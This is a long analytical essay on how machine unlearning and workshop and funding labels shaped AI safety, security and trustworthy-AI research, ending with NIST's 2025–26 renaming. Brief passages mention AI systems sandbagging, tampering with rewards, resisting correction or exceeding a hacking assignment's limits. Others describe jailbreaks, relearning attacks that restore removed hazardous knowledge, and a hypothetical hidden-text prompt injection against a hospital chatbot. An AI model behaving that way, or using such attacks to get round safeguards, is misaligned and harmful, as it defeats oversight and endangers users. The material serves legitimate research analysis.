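Differential privacy limits memorisation in advance by restricting how much any single record can affect the model. Unlearning is meant for use after training, when someone asks a company to delete their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to such deletion, with exceptions. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still disputed whether this right extends to models trained on the data. Machine learning researchers often assume that it does.

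To make a model unlearn one person's data, a company first puts that person's records in a "forget set" and everything else in a "retain set". Deciding what belongs in the forget set can be hard. If someone asks a company to remove photographs of them, it must decide whether to include family pictures, or pictures in which they are in the background.

The company then changes the model. The surest method is to train a new one without the forget set, but this is usually far too expensive for a large language model. Some methods reduce the cost by setting up the original training so that only part of the model needs retraining. Others adjust the existing model, for example by training it to do worse on the forget set.

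Finally, the company tests the result. If D is the full training data and F is the forget set, the usual goal is

unlearned model ≈ model trained from scratch on D without F

A common test of whether a record has been removed from a model is a membership inference attack, in which someone tries to work out whether the record was in the training data. Even perfect removal doesn't guarantee that the model will never output the information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

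### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The Center for AI Safety led the project, with partners that included Scale AI, Berkeley and MIT. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and removed sensitive items, to avoid publishing anything too dangerous.

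Li and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge of whole subjects from a model, which they could not specify with a list of records. They used collections of biology papers and hacking-related documents as samples of the knowledge to remove, and did not train the model on the test questions.

In the first version of their method, called CUT, they compared the model's internal activity after the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". The difference gave them a direction, v, from expert to novice. They then adjusted the model to minimise

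E[ ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c·v)‖² ] + α · E[ ‖h′(z) − h(z)‖² ]

Here x is hazardous text, z is ordinary text, h is the original model's internal activity, and h′ is the adjusted model's. The first term pushes activity on hazardous text in the novice direction, and c sets how far. The second term keeps activity on ordinary text the same, and α sets that term's weight. A later version, RMU, also disturbs the model's activity on hazardous text and preserves it on other text.

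The table shows the results of CUT on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Guessing would score 25 percent on each test.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.5% | 57.0% |

The model's general knowledge fell only slightly overall, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

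They also checked whether unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. Probes of the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. In a test on a larger model, an automatic jailbreak worked on the original version in under 50 steps but produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. That was encouraging, but they tried the jailbreak on only two questions.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

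Later research suggests that the knowledge often remains after unlearning. A model can do badly on WMDP without losing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that reduced Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent by redirecting the model's internal activations while it ran. The method didn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge stored in them must have remained.

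The benchmark's questions may also be a poor match for the texts that models are supposed to forget. *SHRED* (2026) searched those texts for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found even one such word for only 46 percent of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model might therefore still be able to answer many of the questions after the influence of those texts was perfectly removed. A score near 25 percent may mean that the method suppressed much more than its target.

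Indirect questions can also recover knowledge that a model was trained to forget. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested questions that require several steps of reasoning. For five unlearning methods, including RMU, these questions recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge than simple questions did in most of the models tested. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers the explanation that some neurons seem to learn to suppress the knowledge during unlearning, while the knowledge stays in the model.

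Further training is a harsher test, and it matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote that attackers could consistently undo existing protections with at most several hundred training steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless data tended to bring forgotten content back, so attackers may not need dangerous material.

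O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. This method is close to training a model without the unwanted data, which privacy researchers had long considered the surest form of unlearning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as Bogen and colleagues had warned.

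These findings show that a low WMDP score is poor evidence of forgetting. They come from international research, and most concern small open models. Unlearning may still be useful in a commercial chatbot, where the company can also filter answers and prevent outsiders from retraining the model.

### What unlearning kept from privacy research

Unlearning was clearly redirected from privacy to safety, but the technique moved more than the privacy researchers did. A safety organisation led the WMDP project, so it was partly a case of new researchers entering the field. Some of the people were the same, including co-author Shashwat Goel, who had already published on unlearning. Katherine Lee and Matthew Jagielski, two of Carlini's co-authors on the memorisation paper, have since joined OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Both had been at Google DeepMind, though, so their moves are little evidence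 about US universities.

Bogen and colleagues argue that methods which only stop a model from producing certain outputs have more in common with alignment than with unlearning. On that view, some safety researchers were doing alignment but calling it unlearning, a term borrowed from privacy research.

Safety work on unlearning kept the forget and retain sets from privacy research. People may have a legal right to make a company delete their data, and California sets a deadline for the company to comply. Nobody has a comparable right to make a model forget virology, so the developer decides whether to remove that knowledge. The standard of success also changed, because suppressing an answer may be enough to stop a would-be attacker but probably wouldn't satisfy a law that required a company to remove someone's data.

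This supports the view that the new uses no longer serve the old purpose. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) judged unlearning most viable for privacy and legal compliance, arguing that specific data is easier to remove than a general ability, which a model may rebuild from harmless knowledge. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Barez and colleagues still focused on safety because earlier surveys had concentrated on privacy. Some privacy researchers object to the safety label.

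The opposite view is that safety research broadened the purpose of these methods. A biological attack could harm millions of people, and unlearning might protect them without their having to file a deletion request. Safety research has also produced tougher tests of unlearning. If a little extra training can restore a subject that was removed from a model, it may also restore a person's records, and privacy researchers need to know that. The same argument applies to interpretability, because an explanation given to a loan applicant is useful only if it is true, and studying the model's internals could help to check it.

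The second view is more convincing about methods than about the people the older work was meant to serve. Better tests for hidden knowledge would help with deletion requests, but lowering a model's score on virology does not help someone whose address is still in the model.

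## Safety workshops and tracks at machine learning and security conferences

The large machine learning conferences have a main programme of full papers, selected by competitive review, and a set of short workshops that researchers propose and run themselves. A workshop is an easy place to try out a new name for a subject. Since 2021, several well-known robustness researchers have organised workshops with "safety" in the title.

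### How a workshop influences researchers

The *Call for Papers* (2021) for the ICLR workshop "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems" listed seven topics, beginning with adversarial attacks, and limited submissions to four pages. A doctoral student with an unfinished paper on attacks could see that it qualified. Submitting it carried little risk, because the workshop had no official proceedings and the student could still send a longer version to a full conference.

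Accepted authors gave a talk or presented a poster, which they could list on a CV. According to the workshop's page, ICLR (2021), the best paper won $1,000 and the runner-up $500, and 25 people, 15 of them at US institutions, received free conference registration. Authors had to persuade reviewers that their papers belonged at the workshop, so they had good reason to mention safety in the first paragraph.

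Organisers also draw people in by recruiting reviewers, so a robustness researcher could soon be judging what counted as a good safety paper. Red Teaming GenAI (2024), a NeurIPS workshop on red-teaming, asked authors to nominate a potential reviewer when they submitted. The Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024), at the same conference, let volunteers sign up through a form and promised to thank them publicly.

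The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 went much further by paying researchers to discuss catastrophic risk. Its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, engaging with existing arguments about that risk or with strategies for reducing it. A researcher with a finished paper on adversarial robustness could therefore compete for the second $50,000 without running another experiment. This was close to paying researchers to relabel existing work, though some who read the arguments carefully might also have come to believe them.

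Students could earn similar rewards and build a career under the older labels, without using the word "safety". For example, organisers of AdvML Frontiers, a workshop series on adversarial machine learning, have hosted a "Rising Star" award for senior doctoral students and postdocs, which dates from 2021.

### Workshop names before ChatGPT

"Safety" was already in use at these conferences. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes a meeting of about 100 people, with papers on how learning systems could avoid catastrophic mistakes and on a private market in AI regulation. AISafety (2022), a workshop at the general AI conference IJCAI, focused more on safety engineering, with topics including system architecture and monitoring a system while it runs. The organisers of TSRML (2022), a NeurIPS workshop on "trustworthy and socially responsible" machine learning,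 complained that workshops on robustness lacked a central theme of social responsibility. Researchers could submit suitable papers to NeurIPS that year under either that label or "ML safety".

A list of *Related Workshops* on the website of BANDS, a 2023 workshop on backdoors, shows how often the names changed:

- 2017: "Machine Learning and Computer Security"
- 2019: "Security and Privacy of Machine Learning"
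- 2020: "Towards Trustworthy ML"
- 2021: "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems"
- 2022: "Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning"

Workshop titles did not move steadily towards "safety". In 2021 the website that hosted the ICLR workshop also hosted one at CVPR, a computer vision conference, titled *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems*. Organisers seem to have chosen names partly to suit the audience.

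The 2021 ICLR workshop was still meant to bring together computer security researchers, who studied worst-case attacks, and safety researchers, who studied constraints such as a self-driving car never hitting a pedestrian. ICLR's page for *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* lists Bo Li, Dawn Song and Cihang Xie among the organisers. Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes and registrations with a $3,000 grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations*.

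The winning papers were fairly ordinary trustworthy-ML research. One proposed a fairer and more robust way to train models on data spread across many devices. The runner-up, RobustBench, was a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. The list of topics ended with "Futuristic concerns about AI safety."

### New workshops and tracks after 2022

ICML's 2024 workshop on the *Next Generation of AI Safety* is an example of robustness researchers adopting the safety label. Its nine organisers included Aleksander Madry and Shibani Santurkar, who had both received Open Philanthropy's robustness grants. Madry had also been a keynote speaker at ICML's AdvML Frontiers workshop, *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022). According to its page (ICML, 2024), the safety workshop covered content moderation, synthetic data and training methods, and its organisers asked how to build safeguards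 for "tomorrow's AI systems". These are mostly problems of large generative models, so the workshops' subject had changed too.

Other organisers tried to keep safety and ethics together. NeurIPS hosted the first workshop on *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), whose organisers included Samuel Bowman and David Krueger, who work on alignment, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies bias in language technology. SoLaR's organisers committed themselves to "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" in their *Call for Papers* (2024). SoLaR (2025) moved to COLM, a conference on language models, and its invited talks included one on safety and ethics in health care and another on institutions and states seeking power after AGI.

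Safety organisations ran their own events around the big conferences. FAR.AI held the *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) just before ICML. Its programme included robustness, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests. The Center for AI Safety's NeurIPS workshop that December, which it describes in *AISN #45* (2024), was about AI agents.

A conference can give a subject more weight by creating a track, whose papers appear in the main proceedings. AAAI, a large general AI conference, added a track on AI alignment in 2025. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI started its own conference in Paris the same year.

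Some robustness researchers changed what they studied but kept calling it adversarial machine learning. In 2022 the organisers of the AdvML Frontiers workshop asked for work on adversarial training, certified defences, fairness and explanation. *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) put attacks on large models that handle both text and images first in its list of topics, and still did not list safety. People from the safety community had been taking part anyway. The 2022 workshop accepted a paper by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and another by a Stanford team on making models harder to adapt for harmful purposes.

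The Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is the clearest case of a venue keeping the older "trustworthy" label. Papernot (2022) posted the first announcement, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, six months before ChatGPT came out. IEEE (2022) invited papers on attacks, defences, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability. SaTML publishes formal proceedings and accepts papers of up to 12 pages, so an acceptance there probably helps a student more than a workshop poster. For the 2026 conference in Munich, IEEE (2025) listed nearly the same subjects but dropped accountability and transparency. Although language models had changed a great deal since 2022, the organisers evidently saw no need to call the field AI safety.

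### Safety topics at security conferences

AISec, the longest-running computer security workshop on AI, is held alongside the ACM's main security conference, CCS. In the call for the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI" was the last item in a long list. In the call for the *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), the organisers gave "AI Safety and Trustworthiness" its own heading, with ten topics.

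The table compares that call with the one for the ICLR workshop in 2021.

| Subject | ICLR workshop, 2021 | AISec, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks and defences | Three of the seven topics | Mostly under security; red-teaming of large models under safety |
| Privacy | Not listed | Under security and privacy |
| Fairness | Not listed | Not named; "AI Ethics" under safety |
| Interpretability | Listed | Not listed |
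| Highly capable AI | "Futuristic concerns about AI safety" | Under safety: deceptive alignment, dangerous capabilities, oversight and others |

In 2021 the organisers put all topics under "security and safety" without sorting them. In 2026 AISec's organisers kept adversarial ML and differential privacy out of the safety list and filled it mainly with topics from the alignment community, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

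General machine learning conferences were sometimes more inclusive. The Safe Generative AI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024 listed adversarial attacks, privacy, bias and fairness as safety topics in its *Call for Papers*. A fairness researcher would have found it easier to present work as AI safety there than at AISec.

AISec's programme changed less than its call for papers. The 2026 workshop had a morning on AI for security and an afternoon on the security of AI, with no session on safety. One of the four papers that won or nearly won an award tested whether AI agents stay within the limits of a hacking assignment when under pressure to reach a goal. Breaking those limits sounds much like misalignment, but the organisers put the paper under AI for security.

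Elsewhere in security, use of the labels "safety" and "security" varied. A CCS workshop on large AI systems had "Privacy and Safety Analysis" in its title in *LAMPS '24* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), but "Privacy and Security Analysis" in *LAMPS '25* (2025). SeT-LLM (2026), at the data mining conference KDD, put jailbreaks and prompt injection under "security". A new international workshop used both words in its name and drew most of its papers from the UK, according to *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report* (Li, 2026).

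### The size of the events

| Date | Event | Figures and other details |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR | $3,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | ML Safety, NeurIPS | $100,000 in prizes; a Center for AI Safety project |
| February 2023 | First SaTML, Raleigh | Run under the IEEE, with full proceedings |
| December 2023 | First SoLaR, NeurIPS | Twelve organisers from alignment and ethics |
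| July 2024 | Vienna Alignment Workshop | 129 participants |
| July 2024 | Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML | Nine organisers |
| December 2024 | Center for AI Safety workshop on agents, NeurIPS | 51 submissions, 34 accepted |
| February 2025 | First conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Paris |
| Early 2025 | AI alignment track, AAAI | Papers in the main proceedings |
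| October 2025 | AISec, at CCS | 24 papers accepted |
| 2026 | First AI Safety and Security workshop (Li) | 18 submissions, 7 accepted |
| March 2026 | Fourth SaTML, Munich | Still "secure and trustworthy" |
| November 2026 | AISec, at CCS | 39 papers accepted |

The Center for AI Safety accepted two thirds of the papers sent to its 2024 workshop, so a newcomer could get in fairly easily. The main programmes of the big conferences usually accept between a quarter and a third. But the workshop's 34 papers were few compared with the 580 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found in main programmes that year.

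These figures are poor evidence of growing interest, partly because the conferences were growing quickly. In its *Call For Workshop Proposals* for 2021, ICLR told organisers to design workshops that would attract roughly 1 to 10 percent of attendees. If a conference triples in size, a workshop can triple its audience without drawing a larger share of attendees. A bigger conference can also hold more workshops on any topic, including safety.

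AISec's rise from 24 papers to 39 is a fairer comparison because it is the same workshop a year apart. But the organisers started accepting benchmark papers in 2026, which could explain some of the increase.

### Whether the venues came first

Workshops arguably follow demand, because organisers who need a certain share of attendees will propose subjects that are already popular. A forum post, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), announced what it described as the first academic workshop on the subject and called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy". People had already been doing the research for years by then.

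AISec partly fits this account. In 2025, when safety was still one item in the call, the workshop accepted five papers with jailbreaks or prompt injection in their titles. All five came from groups led by US universities: two from Berkeley and one each from Duke, Purdue and Wisconsin–Madison. The organisers added red-teaming to a list of safety topics only the following year, so they can't have created that interest by doing so. But none of the 2025 titles was about deceptive models or the oversight of AI, both of which appear in the 2026 call. On those topics, the organisers were asking for research that their regular authors hadn't been sending.

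The 2022 ML Safety workshop is the best evidence that a venue can lead researchers to a topic. *ML Safety Newsletter #5* (2022) gives a submission deadline of 30 September, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so the organisers weren't responding to the rush of interest in chatbots. They believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risks explicitly. They also apparently thought $50,000 would help to get researchers to write about these risks, which would have been hard to justify if academics had already been keen to do so.

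It is harder to show that taking part changed anyone's later work. Xiangyu Qi, then at Zhejiang University, and Vikash Sehwag of Princeton both received travel awards at the 2021 ICLR workshop. Three years later, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) cited that workshop as an attempt to connect two communities that had developed somewhat separately. Sehwag was a co-author, and Qi had by then moved to Princeton. The workshop may have given them the idea, but the awards went to people already interested in the subject, and by 2024 jailbreaks had given attack researchers a reason to think about safety. A proper test would compare the later papers of researchers whose workshop submissions were accepted with those of researchers whose submissions were rejected.

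## What "safety", "security", "trustworthy" and "responsible" each include

Conference organisers and funders have used all four terms for overlapping lists of topics. Researchers' definitions of them conflict, mainly over which term includes which.

### "Trustworthy" and "responsible"

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) provides the closest thing to an official US definition of "trustworthy". It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system works reliably, is safe, withstands attacks and other shocks, is transparent enough for someone to be held accountable, gives results that people can understand, protects privacy, and keeps harmful bias under control. The list covers most of what trustworthy-ML groups studied before 2022. Safety and security are separate items. A safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.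 A secure system withstands threats such as adversarial examples, poisoned training data and theft of the model. NIST is now revising this framework.

"Responsible" more often describes what organisations do. Stanford HAI defines responsible AI as the practices and governance meant to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial. Its list includes items missing from NIST's, such as environmental sustainability and people's ability to challenge a decision. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a company acts responsibly if it follows good procedures, but its system is trustworthy only if outsiders can verify that the results are safe, reliable, fair and beneficial.

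Other writers disagree about whether trustworthy AI or responsible AI is the broader term. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) treats responsible AI as one dimension of trustworthy AI, while *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) makes trustworthy AI the technical part of a larger scheme for responsibility. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) includes efforts to stop models from misinterpreting their goals under responsible AI, though many people would call that alignment. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is critical of the whole vocabulary and says that many articles on AI ethics present plain safety failures, such as a Tesla crash, as ethical problems.

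### Safety as the prevention of harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. This very broad definition covers research on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as robustness and loss of control. It excludes some research, such as work on whether officials may legitimately hand a decision to an algorithm, or on using AI to create new forms of political representation.

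Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but use a narrower one in practice. They point out that the 2021 ML safety agenda emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", and that the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, gives the danger of powerful misaligned AI as the main reason it exists. They also cite a 2022 guide in which Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Other researchers narrow the field differently, treating it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude proposals to license the largest models and theoretical work on whether AI systems would seek power.

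These selected quotations show that some influential people use the narrow meaning, but not how common it is. Silva and Oduro also used a narrow definition when they counted safety papers, and they put fairness under ethics.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two main reasons for preferring the broad definition. First, it explains what safety projects have in common. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data, and a definition that separates the two harms obscures this shared cause. Second, they argue that a field which judges every project by how much harm it might prevent will prevent more harm than one which rules some projects out in advance. Work on catastrophic risk will still get priority if it has the most merit, though they suspect that it doesn't.

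The explanatory argument is better than the practical one, which almost assumes that a broad field is superior by comparing one that chooses projects on merit with fields that don't. Specialisation can also be useful. Patients benefit from cardiologists who treat only heart disease, and a narrow safety field would do harm mainly if it took money or influence away from work on other dangers.

### Accidents and attacks

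*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), by Lin, Sun and Shroff of Ohio State University, proposes a narrower meaning for "safety", based on intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs from Alice's number, he knows that something has changed. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum. Alice then needs a code that also depends on a secret key:

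- against accidents: S = CRC(m)
- against attackers: S = MAC(m, k)

Here m is the message, k is a key that only Alice and Bob know, S is the number that Alice attaches, and CRC and MAC are two standard ways to calculate it. Bob wants an unaltered message in both cases, but Alice needs a different tool for each.

Lin and colleagues place bias, false statements by chatbots and existential risk under safety, and jailbreaks, poisoned data and the protection of patient records under security. A medical AI system could therefore be secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased. Under these definitions, much of the work that robustness researchers started calling safety counts as security.

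Qi and colleagues, most of them at US institutions, similarly distinguish safety researchers, who protect the world from the system, from security researchers, who protect the system from attackers. This difference helps explain why the two groups disagree about jailbreaks. If a jailbroken chatbot gives useless instructions for a bomb, one can reasonably say nobody is in danger, but a security researcher will still object that the guardrail failed.

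The two groups also calculate risk differently. A fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses may be tolerable, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it can make it happen every time. Qi and colleagues admit that the boundary is sometimes unclear, for example when users provoke a chatbot out of curiosity. Lin and colleagues accept that a flaw can belong to both fields, since an attacker may exploit a bias that arose by accident.

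### How much safety research is ordinary engineering

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety into eight types of risk. They found the papers by searching two databases and following references from 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some examples have the wrong labels. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as an AI system tampering with its own reward or resisting correction. They concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology safe, and that tying it to existential risk may drive away researchers who have other reasons for doing the work.

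Their method favoured this conclusion. They searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so the results were bound to include papers on robustness to noise. They did exclude papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. But they had no search terms for fairness or privacy, so the database search could find papers on those subjects only if the papers also used one of the search terms, though following references could add others. The search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in research on chatbots.

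In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied a larger collection of 3,555 papers, about half from two ethics conferences and half from safety research, and used "responsible AI" as the umbrella term for both fields. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in the safety papers. Both fields studied explanations, faulty benchmarks, privacy and human values, though often for different reasons. Roytburg and Miller describe alignment as a control problem for safety researchers and a justice problem for ethics researchers.

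The table summarises how the labels overlap.

| Label | Core meaning | Deliberate attacks | Fairness | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm from AI | Disputed | Disputed | Included |
| Security | Withstanding attackers | Included | Only if an attacker exploits a bias | Only if an attacker is involved |
| Trustworthy | Meeting several standards that outsiders can check | Included | Included | Not a separate item on NIST's list |
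| Responsible | Good practice and accountability | Included | Included | Not a separate item on Stanford HAI's list |

### One chatbot under four labels

Suppose a university team tests a hospital chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. The team finds that it underestimates the symptoms of a heart attack more often in women than in men. The team also finds that hidden text in an uploaded document can make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. There are at least four honest ways to describe the project:

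- *Safety:* "We measure how often a medical chatbot gives advice that could injure patients, and train it to do so less often."
- *Security:* "We show that hidden text can make a medical chatbot recommend dangerous doses, and we build a defence."
- *Trustworthy:* "We test whether a medical chatbot can be accurate, fair and hard to manipulate at the same time."
- *Responsible:* "We design a procedure for hospitals to audit a medical chatbot and for patients to challenge its advice."

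Each description suggests a different research question and way of measuring success, and would probably appeal to different reviewers.

| Label | Main question | Main metric | Suitable venue | Funder with a record in the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | How often could the advice hurt someone? | Dangerous answers per 1,000 patients | A workshop like Safe Generative AI at NeurIPS | Coefficient Giving, if the results apply to frontier models |
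| Security | Can an attacker control the chatbot? | Attack success rate | AISec | DARPA |
| Trustworthy | Does it meet several standards at once? | Accuracy, the gap between women and men, and attack success | SaTML | NSF |
| Responsible | Who must find and correct its mistakes? | Share of mistakes that the audit catches | FAccT | NSF and its philanthropic partners |

The choice of metric can change which solution looks best. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice to 2 in 1,000 men and 6 in 1,000 women, and the hidden-text attack works 90 percent of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, the average rate of dangerous advice is 4 in 1,000. Retraining that prevents one case per 1,000 people in each group lowers the average to 3, but leaves the gap between the groups at 4 and doesn't stop the attack. A filter that cuts the attack's success rate to 5 percent may not reduce the dangerous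 advice. A safety reviewer would probably prefer the retraining and a security reviewer the filter, while a fairness reviewer would notice that neither closes the gap.

Stanford HAI reports that in recent experiments, training meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. An advantage of calling the project "trustworthy" is that reviewers would expect the team to report such losses.

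A programme's name can be misleading. The 2026 call for Schmidt Sciences' "Science of Trustworthy AI" focused on misalignment, so a proposal about fairness in a hospital chatbot would probably have done badly, even though it would seem to fit the name.

### How two US groups describe their work

University groups often combine the labels. One project at ASSET, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for trustworthy AI, is titled *Robust Machine Learning: From Perturbations to AI Safety*. Its leaders, George Pappas and Hamed Hassani, propose to apply insights from adversarial machine learning to problems in AI safety and to define those problems formally. They list hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), emergent behaviours and existential risks among them. The subtitle suggests a change in the research as well as the label, since the project starts with perturbations, which are small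 changes to a model's inputs, and moves on to different problems. But the project's page is only a few lines long and has no date, so it is better evidence of what Pappas and Hassani intended than of what they did.

The University of Virginia used an even wider mix of labels in October 2026. The UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* announces that Mace AI, a security company, is funding a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's Aikyam Lab to work on "interpretability, explainability, safety, and trustworthiness". Agarwal describes the university's strength as "AI safety and alignment research", while the company's co-founder talks about hackers and whether someone can persuade an AI agent to exceed its permissions. The project seems to fit all these descriptions. The school's own writer may also have influenced the wording, since they had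 reason to mention anything that might interest readers.

The two university pages show that US groups now use old and new labels together. Neither page shows what the group called its work before 2022, so the pages can't show when the groups adopted the word "safety" or whether they stopped using another term.

### Does the choice matter?

Labels arguably just describe research. The hospital chatbot has the same faults whatever the team calls them, and a competent reviewer can look past a title. Lin and colleagues insist that attacks belong to security rather than safety, yet they acknowledge support from both the NSF and Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. Taking money from a safety programme evidently didn't stop them from arguing for a narrower meaning of "safety".

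Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research, and which experts governments consult. They imagine two papers with similar experiments, only one of which explains how its results might apply to more powerful future AI. If safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that paper counts as safety research, even though both sets of experiments contribute equally.

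Qi and colleagues also worry that academics might call for "AI safety" laws and assume that these would cover attacks, while officials who treat safety and security as separate subjects might leave attacks out. This risk has probably grown since 2025, when the US government began to favour the word "security".

The 2026 study by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offers some evidence that projects like the chatbot study do not fit neatly into either field. A language model judged that 95.4 percent of the papers did not seriously engage with or integrate the other field's concerns. Of the 59 papers that did both, none dealt with adversarial robustness, compared with about 20 percent of the disengaged papers. However, the study might class a paper that examines bias and attacks together as disengaged if the paper does not discuss how the two fields relate. The study also does not show that labels caused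 the separation, since the fields have different methods and histories too.

Labels probably matter most when a funder enforces them. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded protection against adversaries, so the chatbot team could have proposed to reduce dangerous advice but not to defend against hidden text. It would have had to drop that half of the project or find another funder. The 2024 NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI had a broader list of safety topics and could have accepted a paper on the whole project.

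## The move from "AI safety" to "AI security" after the 2025 US policy change

From 2025 the US government stopped describing much of its AI work as "safety" and increasingly justified similar research on national security grounds. Academics, meanwhile, were moving toward "safety", and its share of machine learning papers was still rising in 2026, according to the LessWrong count, which is international.

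Officials also use "security" more broadly than computer scientists do. They often mean national security, which covers anything that could help or harm the country's defence. Research to prevent a military AI system from misinterpreting orders can count as national security research, even though no attacker is involved.

### How NIST dropped the word

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, along with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to help develop ways of measuring AI. In the founding notice, NIST (2023) presented the consortium as part of an effort to create "safe and trustworthy" AI. More than 280 organisations eventually joined. According to The National, the Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said imposed "radical left-wing ideas". Donald Trump signed an order on removing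 barriers to American leadership in AI three days after returning to office in January 2025.

In early March NIST sent consortium members a new version of their research agreement. According to a WIRED report, which also appeared in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It had also removed a request for tools to trace where content came from and label synthetic content. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, another copy of the report, reports that the previous agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminated by gender or race.

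In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would "ensure US dominance" of AI standards, as Robertson reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. The consortium kept its name until 29 May 2026, when it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST attributed the change to "newly expanded goals" and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting them.

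NIST kept much of the old sentence about the consortium's purpose. In every version, members will help to find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", but NIST has twice changed what those metrics are for.

| Date | What the metrics should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
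| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

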